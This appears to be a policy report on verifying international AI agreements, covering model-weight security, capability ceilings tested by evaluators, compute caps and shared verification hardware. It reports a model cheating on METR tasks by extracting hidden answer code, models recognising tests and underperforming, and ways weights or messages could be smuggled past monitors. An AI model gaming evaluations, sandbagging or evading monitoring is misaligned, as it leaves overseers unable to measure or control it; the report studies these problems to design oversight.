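Anthropic has been trying out much stronger protection. In May 2026, it doubted that it could cut its systems off from outside networks within one to two years. By 19 October it had built prototypes of isolated working environments and planned to run some models in isolation in the near future. Most of the effort went into finding out how much isolation slows people's work. Anthropic left the matching physical security for later, and has since added data-centre security to a list of improvements due by July 2027. The delay suggests that companies resist isolation because it slows their own research but not their competitors'.

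### What a foreign inspector could check

An inspector from a rival state, or from a body that both sides accept, would have roughly four things to examine.

| Check | What a clean result shows | What the inspector learns about the defences |
|---|---|---|
| Guards, locks, visitor logs, sweeps for hidden devices | An intruder can't easily walk in | The layout and the guards' routine |
| Staff vetting, the number of people with access, two-person approval | One bribed employee probably isn't enough | Whom to bribe |
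| A test attack by an agreed third party | This team failed with this budget | Every weakness the team found |
| The capacity of the links out of the site | A full copy can't leave by network in less than a known time | Little beyond the links themselves |

Three of these checks could weaken the security they examine. RAND's list of attack methods includes using access that the organisation itself has approved and having visitors plant portable devices. A rival's inspector could use both. A USB cable that sells for $180 can give an attacker full remote control of a computer. A company could ask a neutral team to do the testing and report only a pass or a fail, but that team would then hold a list of weaknesses at the world's leading AI companies, and spies would target it instead.

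Passing a security test would also be little evidence that a lab could stop the attackers a rival government worries about most, though failing one would be solid evidence of bad security. RAND stresses that strong protection against one category of attack does nothing to stop the others, and a thief needs only one route that the testers didn't try. At SL3, RAND already asks for an elite outside team with substantial funding and access to the system's design and code, but a state can do a great deal more than that team. American spy agencies reportedly carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011 alone.

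The fourth check is the cheapest, because it comes down to a division:

**time to steal = size of the weights ÷ speed of the link**

A model of two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, would take about four and a half hours to copy out over a link of one gigabit a second, and about six months at one megabit a second. An inspector can confirm the speed of a cable without learning who guards the building. But a company that serves many customers needs far more than a megabit a second, and a thief could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary traffic. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking the model's computations to make that harder. The scheme aims to lengthen a covert theft from minutes or hours to days or years, and so move a system from SL3 towards SL4. Anthropic's October prototype does a related check, confirming that answers come from a particular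 set of weights, and has so far caught one harmless fault. Neither method would stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a disk.

Baker and colleagues leave the general cybersecurity of AI companies largely outside their scheme, though they think parts of the scheme would help with it. Security features in the chips and taps on the cables between them could be used to check rules about what happens inside a cluster. They might also show that every copy of a model is encrypted and that only other monitored chips can decrypt it. Whistleblowers could reveal whether most employees follow the security practices that affect their daily work. An engineer would know if colleagues kept weights on laptops, but probably not if a foreign agency had got in through a supplier, and RAND wants developers at SL3 to secure suppliers down to the air conditioning. Office networks, suppliers and staff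 vetting would stay mostly unchecked.

### Does this need diplomacy at all?

The United States already wants to protect its model weights from Chinese spies, and China wants to protect its own from American spies. Neither needs a treaty for that. Each also has a reason not to help the other, because a government that helped its rival reach SL5 would lock out its own intelligence service. The two could promise not to steal from each other, but neither could check that the other had kept its promise because, according to RAND, the most capable intruders mostly stay hidden for years.

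That argument is strong but incomplete, because the same interest existed in July 2025, when no company was thought to have reached SL3. Governments want the security, but companies pay for it, and much of the damage from a theft would fall on others, which is a reason for domestic regulation. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes that American companies report their protections to their government, which could use the reports to set stricter rules as models improve. It also predicts that companies will rely on their own state's intelligence and security agencies at SL4 and SL5. No government would let a rival's inspectors study defences its own agencies had helped build, so a treaty body could inspect less at higher security levels.

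Theft by criminals and terrorists is a better case for a treaty, because a group that steals a Chinese model can use it against Americans. Baker and colleagues observe that a state that is careful with its own AI may still face the same hazards from other states' systems, and will then have weakened its own industry for nothing. A government that counts only its own losses will therefore buy too little protection. Suppose, with invented figures, that a set of defences costs $300 million and prevents $500 million of expected harm, half of it in each of two countries. Each government would spend $300 million to save itself $250 million, so neither pays, though the two countries together would gain.

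If keeping the model from the rival is worth another $100 million to the owner, the owner's benefit from the defences rises to $350 million, and it buys them without a treaty. Rivalry therefore leads owners to protect the models that rivals most want to steal. A treaty would add more for older or specialised models that rivals don't want but a terrorist could use, and for countries with weak regulators or none. Modest help there, such as a shared written standard and warnings about criminal groups, might do a lot, and it wouldn't require anyone to inspect how a rival secures its weights.

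The measures above protect against outsiders. The sample rule at the start of the report also forbade unauthorised copying, and in an agreement between governments, the owner of the weights is the party most likely to copy them. A government that wants to use a declared model at an undeclared site can take a copy there, because it controls the security around the weights. It has no selfish reason to refrain, so this part of the target does need diplomacy, as well as equipment. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes hardware that would keep custody of the weights, and suggests that it could support international commitments about where models run and who has access to them. The paper also calls protection against the strongest attackers one of the hardest problems in AI security.

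### How long secured weights keep others out

Anyone can legally download the weights of some very capable models. RAND points out that once a developer has published a model, guarding copies of it has no value. Securing the weights of closed models therefore matters only while those models are more capable than the published ones.

Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by only four months on average on Epoch AI's combined index, compared with the roughly three months Epoch estimated in October 2025. The gap is longer for hacking, where Epoch's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matches the scores of closed models from six or seven months earlier. UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, put the lag for the previous version, GLM-5.2, at four to seven months, down from six to ten for earlier models. CAISI,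 its American counterpart, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. The blogger at rud.is considers GLM-5.3 as capable as Anthropic's Mythos 5, but the tests by Epoch and the two institutes are better evidence than his impression.

A rough estimate of validity follows from the lag. Suppose that a new dangerous ability stays dangerous for A months, until defenders have adapted to it, and that open models reach it after L months. If q is the chance that thieves would otherwise get the closed model almost at once, perfect security removes this share of the risk from misuse by outsiders:

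**v = q × L / A**

If q is one half and defenders need 12 months (A), a lag (L) of four months gives 0.17, and the six-and-a-half-month lag for hacking gives 0.27. If defenders need three years, the figures drop to 0.06 and 0.09. Only L comes from measurements, and q and A are guesses. The lag does recur with each new model, so thieves would stay several months behind the frontier.

L is also longer than these lags when a company keeps a model to itself, because the measured lag starts at release. Anthropic held Mythos 5 back from general release while it worked on safeguards and ran a project to secure critical software. That was a sensible use of the delay, which helps defenders only if they act during it. Epoch found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before the fixes reached users.

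Other leaks shorten the delay however well the weights are protected. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) deals with the methods behind the models, some of which an employee can pass on in a brief conversation. Competitors can also train a model on the answers of a better one, which is called distillation. And some people can use a model without having its weights. In April 2026 contractors obtained a key to Anthropic's models and had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks, though nobody took any weights, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

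Negotiators who want to make securing weights more valuable should therefore first try to lengthen L, the delay before open models catch up. Agreed limits on which models developers may publish would lengthen it for every closed model. Such limits would be hard to get, since Chinese companies make many of the strongest open models and publish them deliberately. An agreement to inspect weight security in both countries that did not cover publication would take considerable diplomatic effort to protect a lead of a few months.

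### Who would lose time to it

Protecting model weights from outsiders requires little negotiating effort, because each government can order it at home and anything the two agree on can be limited to standards and warnings. It also requires little inspection effort, as long as domestic regulators do the checking, because the security engineers who test the protection of weights are mostly not the people who would read training logs or count chips.

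Inspections of weight security and of chip use overlap in one respect, because both need people skilled at breaking into systems. Baker and colleagues want skilled attackers to test the chip monitors and tamper-proof cases that other rules depend on, and the best candidates already work for AI companies or intelligence agencies. A government that can lend only a few of them to a joint inspectorate should assign them to the monitoring equipment, because both sides have to trust it, while the company's own government can test how well the weights are protected.

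Securing model weights against their owner takes the most effort. It requires negotiators, because states would have to accept limits on how they use their own models, and it requires the same scarce hardware specialists as a cap on training runs. As a separate project, it would probably be a worse use of that effort than controlling compute, because a copy of a model takes up a few terabytes on a disk, while the chips to run it at scale fill a building.

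## Inspecting capability: evaluations with an agreed ceiling

Unlike counting chips or locking up weights, enforcing a capability ceiling, such as the sample rule's 60 per cent on a hacking test, requires somebody to find out what a model can do. Developers already run such tests on many models. To turn one into a limit, governments also have to agree on what a developer must do when a model scores too high.

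### Stop, or add safeguards

The developer might have to end the training run, keep the finished model switched off, or add safeguards. In an example from Baker and colleagues, if tests suggest that a model would make weapons of mass destruction unmanageably easier to get, the developer must deal with the problem, and prove with further tests that it has, before releasing the model on a large scale.

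A stopping rule and a safeguards rule call for tests on different versions of a model. A stopping rule concerns what the model could do for anyone who had it, so evaluators need a version that doesn't refuse requests. A safeguards rule concerns what customers can get the model to do, so evaluators need the version on sale. When METR (2026) examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI supplied both the final model and a "railfree" one, presumably without the usual refusals. The stopping rule protects more, because nobody can steal a model that was never built. It is also much harder to negotiate, because a developer may have to abandon work it has already paid for.

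Developers can't test a model before it exists, so they can cross the ceiling in the middle of a training run and learn about it afterwards. The rule therefore has to fix how often they test during training. Stelling and colleagues gave one company's safety framework zero for evaluation frequency because it set no interval in either time or computation. The company wrote only that it "typically" repeats evaluations as a model nears or completes training, when it would already have the weights of any model that had crossed the ceiling.

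### Testing a rival's model

To check a Chinese model against the hacking ceiling, American evaluators would need to confirm that they are testing the right model, protect both sides' secrets, and use a test that accurately measures hacking ability. Scher and Thiergart think engineers have nearly solved the first two problems in theory, at least for simple tests.

The Americans have to hide their test questions from the developer, but the Chinese government has reason to fear questions it can't see. Harack and colleagues give the example of a hidden test of whether a military model recognises a particular camouflage pattern. The result would tell the testers about a weakness in the other side's army.

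A partial solution is to let the Chinese side read the program that runs the test but not the questions. The Americans declare what the questions are for and file a digital fingerprint of them, so the questions can't be swapped later. To check the declaration, Harack and colleagues suggest replacing random parts of the hidden test with public questions on the same subject. If the results change sharply, the declaration was probably false. Experts from neutral states could also read the questions. The Chinese side could still refuse any test, though refusing an obviously harmless one would embarrass it and might count as a breach. Harack and colleagues offer these ideas only as starting points.

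Fingerprints can also confirm that the tested weights match the deployed ones, as they would for a safety procedure. But developers often change a model between outside testing and release, according to Scher and Thiergart. They suggest keeping a secure record of every version, which an inspector could use to confirm that the released model differs from the tested one by only a few changes. They estimate that a reliable way to match the trained, tested and deployed models would take one to four years of work to develop.

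The test also needs a site, and Harack and colleagues propose a "neutral mutually verified data centre" controlled by a third country or an international body. Both governments would check its hardware, staff and locks, and in normal operation nothing would go in or out unless both agreed. Each might keep the right to wipe or destroy every device with memory if it feared a raid. The centre could run without an outside network connection, which suits an evaluation because the test network that the model attacks can be in the same room.

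Construction could plausibly start now, but some of the security problems have no publicly known solution, and letting two rivals inspect everything makes them worse. Inside the centre, the chips would run in the sealed mode that Scher and Thiergart suggest for safety tests. When they wrote in 2024, that mode worked on only one Nvidia H100 at a time, while a two-terabyte model needs at least 25 H100s to hold its weights. Newer chips may not have that limit, but the H100's sealed mode was not designed to resist a state that can open the machine.

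A fixed list of questions may also not be enough. To find out what a model can do, evaluators may have to retrain it slightly or look at its internal workings, and all the code for that work is difficult to write in advance. Scher and Thiergart think human inspectors in the trusted data centre might do better than sealed chips in that case. But inspectors remember what they see, so Harack and colleagues consider banning them from working for any state or major AI company for some years afterwards, and in extreme cases making them live at an isolated site.

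After the test, the centre reports one bit, pass or fail. Harack and colleagues mention that inspectors could signal it with a flag that both sides watch from outside the building. A single bit reveals very little, but it also gives no warning that a model is close to the ceiling, because a model that scores 59 against a ceiling of 60 passes just like one that scores 5. If the Americans could repeat the test with a different ceiling each time, seven results would be enough to find the model's score to the nearest point, since seven bits distinguish 128 values. So an agreement would have to limit the number of verdicts as well as the number of inspections.

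### What the British tests measured

The best public example of a test for which negotiators could set a ceiling is "The Last Ones," a simulated company network built by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). An attacker has to complete 32 steps, from reconnaissance to taking over the whole network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's model was the first to finish, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

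A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer version of the same model, which finished the first network in six of ten attempts and a second, "Cooling Tower," in three of ten. The April version had never finished Cooling Tower.

Evaluation results indicate danger much more directly than a count of training operations. A minister knows what to worry about if she hears that a model, working alone, took over a weakly defended company network in three of ten attempts, but she would learn almost nothing from hearing that it was trained with 10^26 operations. Tests also detect improvements from better algorithms or from longer computation at the time of use, which a cap on training runs misses. Scher and Thiergart similarly argue that evaluations would track progress in a race between states more directly than compute thresholds would.

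A legal model can also become an illegal one without changing its name. Under a ceiling of five successes in ten, the April version of Mythos Preview would have passed and the May version would have failed. AISI remarks that capability can jump notably without a new release. Developers would therefore have to retest after substantial updates, or inspectors would be relying on test results for a version no longer in use.

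Ten attempts is also a small sample. If the two versions had been equally good at The Last Ones, luck alone would have given the newer one a lead this large nearly one time in five, though its success at Cooling Tower makes luck a less likely explanation. The error can be worse when the test enforces a ceiling. Suppose the treaty forbids any model that would finish the network more than half the time, and a model fails the test if it finishes more than five of ten attempts. A forbidden model with a true success rate of 60 per cent would still pass 37 per cent of the time, and a legal model with a true rate of 40 per cent would fail about one time in six.

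A test of 100 attempts cuts the forbidden model's chance of passing to about 3 per cent, but costs ten times as much to run. Retakes raise the chance: if the developer could resubmit the model after a trivial change, the model would have about a 75 per cent chance of passing at least one of three ten-attempt tests. The treaty should require evaluators to pool the attempts from all tests, or to treat any failure as final until the developer has shown a real reduction in the model's ability.

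Two governments could accept every AISI score and still disagree widely about where to set the ceiling. AISI's test networks have no active defenders and don't penalise the model for setting off alarms, so AISI can't say whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system. According to Epoch AI, some sceptics have pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks and that GPT-5.5's launch caused no catastrophe. Anthropic thought Mythos Preview dangerous enough to start a project worth over $100 million to secure critical software.

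### When the scale runs out

Before April 2025 no model could complete any of AISI's expert-level hacking tasks. A year later Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73 per cent of the time. AISI also has a set of shorter, self-contained tasks, six of which it estimates would take a human expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five.

METR instead measures software work with a "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a human expert needs. At the end of January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, and the number of tasks of eight hours or longer rose from 14 to 31. By 8 May, about 14 weeks later, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the new set.

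Saturation is less of a problem for checking a ceiling than for tracking a trend. If the ceiling is well within the range of difficulty the tasks cover, a model that solves all of them has clearly crossed it, and evaluators don't need to know by how much. But governments will probably set a ceiling above the capabilities of existing models, so evaluators will need tasks that no existing model can do. They will then have little evidence about whether models fail a task because it is hard or because it contains a mistake.

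METR's examination of GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in another way, because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard software. In one task it extracted hidden code that gave away the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended on how it treated the cheating attempts, as the table shows. The last column applies an invented ceiling of 16 hours.

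| How METR counted the cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent range | Under a 16-hour ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Legal |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Forbidden |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure | Forbidden |

METR regards none of these as a robust measurement. It still concluded, from the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI had shared, that the model wasn't far beyond the state of the art and didn't cross OpenAI's critical threshold for AI that improves itself. That is a reasonable way to advise the public, but a rival government wouldn't accept the developer's own scores as proof of compliance with a treaty. OpenAI also had a legal right to stop METR from publishing conclusions based on confidential information. METR didn't change its conclusions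 at OpenAI's request, and it warned readers not to treat the exercise as formal oversight.

Evaluators usually count cheating as failure, which is sensible when developers want high scores. Under a ceiling developers want low scores, and a model that cheats would help them, because each cheated task lowers its measured ability. A treaty would have to require either rerunning the task in a better environment, which takes time, or presuming that the model could have solved it, which would sometimes be unfair.

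The estimates were very uncertain even before the tasks ran out. METR estimated the time horizon of the earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. AISI estimates that METR's time horizons have doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024. At that rate, the gap between 75 and 350 minutes equals roughly nine months of progress, and the gap between 5 and 40 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol equals about a year. Negotiators could set the legal ceiling a year's progress below the level they fear, much as Shavit proposed setting a compute ceiling a factor of two below it, but developers would object to losing that year.

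### How hard did the testers try?

A score also depends on how hard the testers try to get a good performance. AISI normally limits each short task to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, so that it can compare models over time. It also gives the models only simple supporting software, or "scaffold." AISI points out that both choices make its scores understate what the models can do. Without the token limit, recent models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon for them. GPT-5.5 always solved all but one of the long tasks within the limit, and it solved that one every time without the limit. On the simulated networks, AISI allows 100 million tokens and expects that models would do better with more.

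A ceiling of 60 per cent means little until the treaty also fixes the token budget, the scaffold and the number of attempts. Fixing them allows a fair verdict between two countries, but a criminal can ignore these limits and spend as much as the target is worth. Harack and colleagues note that users often keep discovering what a model can do for months after its release, and that evaluators should always treat a result as a lower bound on the model's ability.

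The greatest weakness of a capability ceiling is that tests can't reliably show that a model is below it. A score above the ceiling is strong evidence of a violation, and the model's owner can hardly dispute it. But when a model scores below the ceiling, evaluators know only how it performed under those conditions. The model may be safe, or the testers may not have tried hard enough. Some models can also tell when they are being tested, and a model may perform below its real ability, with or without its developer's help, which makes a low score even less reliable. Compute accounting doesn't have this weakness, because it puts an upper limit on hidden work.

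Scher and Thiergart think it may be impossible to prove that testers have drawn out the full ability of a sufficiently advanced model. One remedy Harack and colleagues suggest for a developer that deliberately hides abilities is effectively a compute cap, since it would limit models to somewhat below the smallest size that could pose a serious threat.

### The price of one evaluation

Published figures cover only part of the work an evaluation requires. METR says that one time-horizon evaluation involves about 1,000 runs, six for each task. The runs could in theory finish in about a day, but in practice equipment breaks and tasks need repair. Staff must first learn how the model behaves and choose a scaffold, and afterwards several people check suspicious runs for cheating. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks, but METR doesn't say how many staff it requires in total.

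If five people work on it for two weeks, the evaluation takes 10 person-weeks. It covers mainly software, machine learning and some hacking. A treaty might cover four subjects, including biology, which would take about 40 person-weeks for each model. The light audit in the earlier illustration took the same amount of work, but it covered the safety procedures of a whole company.

Computing costs less than staff. *AutoformBench* (2026), a test of whether models can turn advanced mathematics into a form that a computer can check, cost $125,606 for nine models, about $14,000 each. Unsuccessful runs accounted for 62 per cent of the cost, and attempts at the 59 tasks that no model solved cost about 50 per cent more per run than attempts at the others. A ceiling test would consist largely of such tasks, since it has to show what models can't do. Ten attempts at AISI's 32-step network could use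 up to a billion tokens, which would cost $10,000 at an assumed price of $10 per million.

These costs haven't fallen with the price of computing. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that a given level of performance has become much cheaper, but the cost of testing models has stayed level or risen because developers now build larger models that reason for longer. It also warns that newer tests, in which models carry out long tasks, are becoming prohibitively expensive for small academic groups. The added expense would be negligible for a government.

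The number of tests matters more than the work each one takes. Suppose that companies in the two countries release 12 frontier models a year. At 40 person-weeks each, testing them all takes 480 person-weeks, or 12 people working 40 weeks a year. If each model also gets four substantial updates, and each update needs a full retest, the total rises to 2,400 person-weeks, or 60 people. Shorter retests would reduce the total, perhaps by a lot, but they are more likely to miss the kind of jump that AISI saw between April and May.

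Tests become less useful over time as questions leak, developers train on similar material, and hard tasks stop being hard. To know how difficult a new task is, evaluators pay experts to do it. METR uses professionals with about five years' experience on average. Having three experts do each of thirty new 16-hour tasks would take 1,440 hours, or 36 person-weeks, and tasks twice as long would take twice that. AISI has timed human experts on only a little over a third of its short tasks and has few timings for the six longest, which suggests that evaluators already struggle to do this work.

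A rich government could afford sixty evaluators, since the British institute alone has more than 100 technical staff. Yet METR, which has less capacity, said in spring 2026 that it couldn't promise to cover every notable release, and it had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. A research group can skip models, but a treaty body that did so would leave the limit unenforced for them.

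### The same test with and without a ceiling

The evaluators who check whether a developer ran its safety tests could also enforce a capability ceiling with almost no retraining. Enforcing it would take more work, because they would have to run the tests themselves or watch them closely, whereas an inspector checking procedures might read a report and rerun a sample. Scher and Thiergart judge that self-reported scores provide very little confidence on their own.

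In exchange, governments get a rule that can stop a dangerous model, which a duty to test and publish can't do. But the threat of being stopped also changes how developers test. An honest company that only has to report its results has good reasons to look hard for dangerous abilities, since it would rather find them before its customers do. Its staff know the model best and have the most time with it, but if a high score costs the company a model worth billions, they will be under pressure to stop looking early. Some of the information that makes testing useful would therefore be lost once a test score became a limit. One way to avoid this is for outsiders to run the test that decides whether a model exceeds the limit, while the company's own findings trigger only a duty to add safeguards.

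The ceiling also holds only if evaluators can test every relevant model, including those a government would rather hide. They can test models already on sale remotely, through the same service that customers use, and if the weights are public they can download them and remove the refusals. Many of the strongest Chinese models have public weights, so American evaluators can examine them thoroughly without China's permission, while Chinese evaluators can test the leading American models only as customers, with the filters on. China would therefore gain more than the United States from a neutral data centre, and might offer something in return for one.

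Models that a company or ministry keeps for its own use are harder to inspect. Scher and Thiergart think intelligence agencies could often infer from economic or military effects that a rival had a very capable model. But they say the use of such a model for hacking or for developing further AI may be difficult to detect.

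## When checking one target makes the others cheaper

A government that hides a model from evaluators evades both a capability ceiling and a duty to test every model, so inspectors who search for hidden models enforce both rules at once. Premise 3 of the argument against procedures is that this kind of overlap is small, so work on procedures doesn't make limits easier to check. The premise is true for some procedures and false for others, depending on which checks a procedure needs and what equipment those checks leave behind.

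### What each rule needs

Baker and colleagues defined four subgoals that cover a broad ban: 1.A and 1.B for declared work, and 2.A and 2.B for undeclared work. They add in an appendix that narrower rules need fewer checks.

A cap on chips owned needs only 2.B, the search for hidden sites, because the rule is indifferent to what the chips do.

Checking that a company has done a required piece of work takes only 1.A. For example, a rule might require a company to answer customers with the model it claims to be using instead of a cheaper one. Inspectors check that the declared work is genuine and can ignore whatever else the company does.

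Verifying a ban on some kind of development takes nearly all four checks, but inspectors don't have to examine the chips that serve customers in detail if they can show by other means that those chips aren't training anything. For instance, cloud companies might classify their customers' work, or engineers might lock chips into small groups that are impractical for training. This approach may not keep working, because Baker and colleagues think developers may increasingly train new models on the output of existing ones, so a chip that seems only to be answering questions could be producing training data.

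"Developers must test every frontier model" sounds like a duty, which would make it cheap to check. Logically it is a ban:

**every frontier model has had its test = no untested frontier model exists**

Suppose a state declares five frontier models, and inspectors confirm that each one went through the agreed tests. The state has kept the rule only if it has no undeclared sixth model, and the five results are no evidence of whether one exists. To rule out a sixth model, inspectors have to account for the computing done at known data centres and search for hidden ones, as they would for a cap on training runs.

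| Rule | 1.A Declared work is as described | 1.B It has the required properties | 2.A No other work at known sites | 2.B No hidden sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run agreed tests on one named model | Yes | No | No | No |
| Cap on chips owned | No | No | No | Yes |
| Test every frontier model, including internal ones | Yes | Yes: it had its tests | Yes | Yes |
| Cap on training runs | Yes | Yes, but only by adding up operations | Yes | Yes |
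| Capability ceiling | Yes | Yes, and this is the hardest part | Yes | Yes |
| Owner keeps weights inside named sites | Yes | Yes: the model runs only there | Yes | Yes, including small ones |
| Protect weights from thieves | No | No | No | No |

The rows for the chip cap and the single duty follow the appendix directly, and the others apply the same reasoning to the sample rules. A universal testing duty and a cap on training runs need the same checks except in the 1.B column. Protection against thieves shares no checks with the other rules in the table because it depends on guards, vetting and office networks, but it does compete with them for security engineers who could work on both.

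The sample procedure at the start of the report takes less effort to enforce than universal testing because it applies only when a company releases a model. Companies advertise their releases, so inspectors can find most of the relevant models by reading the news. They would still have to confirm a model's size, because a developer could falsely claim that it fell below the threshold of 10^26 operations. Baker and colleagues also warn that checks on public products would miss large private uses, such as disinformation campaigns, hacking operations and unsafe research. Amodei's proposal to cover internal models would close that gap, but the rule would then need all four checks.

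A cheat will go where detection is least likely, so the search for hidden sites limits how well inspectors can enforce every rule with a "Yes" in the last column. Suppose, with invented figures, that inspectors would catch 40 per cent of cheating at hidden sites and 70 per cent everywhere else. The detection rate is then 40 per cent for the chip cap, the run cap, the ceiling and the testing duty alike, and a better search that raises it to 55 improves all four. Assume, as before, that a compute cap removes 40 per cent of the risk, that procedures remove 10, and that other states always respond effectively. The 15 extra points then add 0.06 to the risk reduction if only the cap is in force, and 0.075 if the testing duty is too, for the same amount of searching.

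*How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals for AI agreements and finds that they give more attention to monitoring known chips than to finding hidden ones. It concludes that if inspectors can't find hidden facilities, they monitor only the compute that states choose to show. This applies equally to a testing requirement and a cap, so governments have reason to fund the search whichever rule they prefer.

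### Shared equipment and separate work

Harack and colleagues describe how one installation could be used to check compliance with many rules. While a data centre is running, security features in its chips or devices on its network produce fingerprints of the code, data and weights. The verifier keeps these fingerprints, which reveal nothing by themselves. Later, the party being checked takes the actual files to a neutral data centre, which confirms that they match the fingerprints, runs a program both sides have approved and reports the result.

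Only that program changes from rule to rule. For a cap on training runs, it adds up operations. For a capability ceiling, it runs the hacking test. For a safety procedure, it might confirm that the weights now serving customers are the ones that passed.

Baker and colleagues list the other equipment that inspectors would need, and most of it is similarly indifferent to the rule.

| Equipment or channel | What it does | Checks it serves |
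|---|---|---|
| Chip register and custody records | Follow chips from the factory to a declared site | 2.B |
| Network taps | Record samples or fingerprints of the traffic between machines | 1.A, 2.A |
| Analog sensors | Measure power or heat to see whether chips did more work than their owner declared | 2.A |
| Trusted clusters | Re-run samples of declared work and test declared models on computers that both sides have secured | 1.A, 1.B |
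| Whistleblower channel | Lets staff report violations safely | All four |

If this shared equipment costs F, the work that only procedures require costs p, and the work that only a cap requires costs c, then enforcing both rules costs F + p + c. Dropping procedures but keeping the cap saves only p. If F is large compared with p, the two rules are complements, because paying to enforce the cap covers most of the cost of enforcing procedures. If F is small, or procedures don't use the shared equipment, the rules compete for the same weeks of work.

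In the earlier example of 100 inspector-weeks, whether to enforce both rules depends on whether they can share equipment. Inspectors had to spend 40 weeks on equipment before work on compute detected anything. Suppose a testing duty also needs 40 weeks of equipment work. If the equipment is separate, an inspectorate that enforces both rules has 20 weeks left for inspection and reaches a total of 0.14. Dropping procedures would leave 60 weeks for compute and raise the total to 0.28. But if one installation serves both rules, the inspectorate can divide the 60 weeks, spend about 12 of them on procedures and reach 0.32. Dropping procedures would then free only those 12 weeks and lower the total.

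The saving in inspection effort depends on which target comes first. Baker and colleagues think that counting the operations in a declared training run needs no significant new research. Testing the same model for dangerous abilities might take 10 person-weeks per subject, by the estimate used for capability ceilings. So a government that can already enforce universal testing could add a cap on training runs with very little extra inspector time, while one that starts with a cap would have to find evaluators for every model if it added testing later. This is nearly the opposite of premise 3, though only for testing duties that use the shared equipment.

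Negotiators can reuse some of their work as well. Harack and colleagues say states must decide, among other things, where to put the verification equipment, how certain the verifier has to be, which chips the agreement covers, and whether software alone can judge compliance. These questions arise for a testing duty as much as for a cap, so governments that have answered them once can reuse most of the answers. Even after cooperating successfully on testing, they would still have to agree on the cap itself, and a number that makes a company stop building something is likely to be the hardest item to negotiate.

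A state that evades the shared taps evades every rule that relies on them. Baker and colleagues therefore want several independent layers of verification, and Harack and colleagues suggest running the chip-based and network-based methods side by side. The extra layers use up part of the effort that sharing saves. In the example, a second 40-week installation built purely as a backup would leave the inspectorate with 20 weeks, the same as if each rule had needed its own equipment.

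Whistleblower channels are the easiest item to share between the two targets, but a channel designed only for safety procedures would miss many of the people who know about hidden compute. Baker and colleagues list who would know about each kind of violation. AI researchers and senior officials would know about a false declaration, while a secret data centre would also involve builders, maintenance crews, chip and energy suppliers, and finance staff. Extending a channel to electricians and accountants takes publicity and translators more than a new reporting system. Financial rewards may also help. Scher points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which offers people who report financial crime 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. Engineers in a state programme may be too loyal or frightened to respond to such an offer.

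### How much of this exists

The Oxford Martin report by Harack and colleagues rates how verifiable different kinds of agreement would be today and after five years of serious effort. States could already verify agreements to pool AI resources for a common goal, and agreements to share chips or knowledge about AI risks if the giver can tolerate the danger of misuse. Over the five years, the rating for rules about what data centres compute goes from "no" to "yes", joint detection of AI emergencies from "no" to "maybe", and rules on AI weapons only from "very limited" to "limited".

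Safety procedures and compute caps share a single rating, for rules on data-centre computation. This supports the view that both depend on the same missing equipment, but the rating is too coarse to settle the matter, since inspectors could already count chips and read test records.

The same report expects new security features inside AI chips to take years, because companies would have to design and manufacture the chips, then replace much of the existing stock. Devices outside the chips might take as little as several months of focused work to design, build and deploy, though the report leaves open how difficult, costly and slow installing the network-based version at scale would be. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds, however, that the international proposals all rely on mechanisms that don't yet exist at the standard governments would need, including meters inside chips,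 proof that a training run followed the rules, and ways to check private data without exposing it.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* has the most detailed design for a shared device. The device would fingerprint the traffic in and out of a data centre and scrub the places in that traffic where somebody could hide a message. Optical splitters would let the prover see exactly what the verifier receives, so neither side would have to trust the other's electronics. The paper estimates that a demonstration device would cost about as much as a small team for a few months, plus fairly cheap parts. The design is meant to work for sites with 100,000 chips or more.

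Inspectors would later choose fingerprints at random and require the prover to produce the traffic behind them for checking in a separate facility. The number of checks they need follows the same formula as Shavit's samples of chip records. The device makes it hard to send the results of secret work out through the wires, but it doesn't stop the work, and somebody still has to guard the building against disks and hidden transmitters. It also doesn't show whether the declared work was allowed, because that depends on the rule, and the device would produce the same evidence under any rule.

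In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Naci Cankaya says that engineers could add network taps to any AI data centre, and that the evidence from them could support agreements on either safety standards or restraint in development.

Two companies are now testing verification equipment. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes the firm's own pilot, which combines network taps with recomputation of declared work on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a startup, has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers inside a research cluster. A government-funded team tries to defeat it, controls the test plan and publishes the results, including the failures. Lucid's arrangement is more informative because a device that only its makers have tested won't persuade a rival government. Both pilots are tiny compared with a data centre of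 100,000 chips, and Amodo stands to gain if governments want its products.

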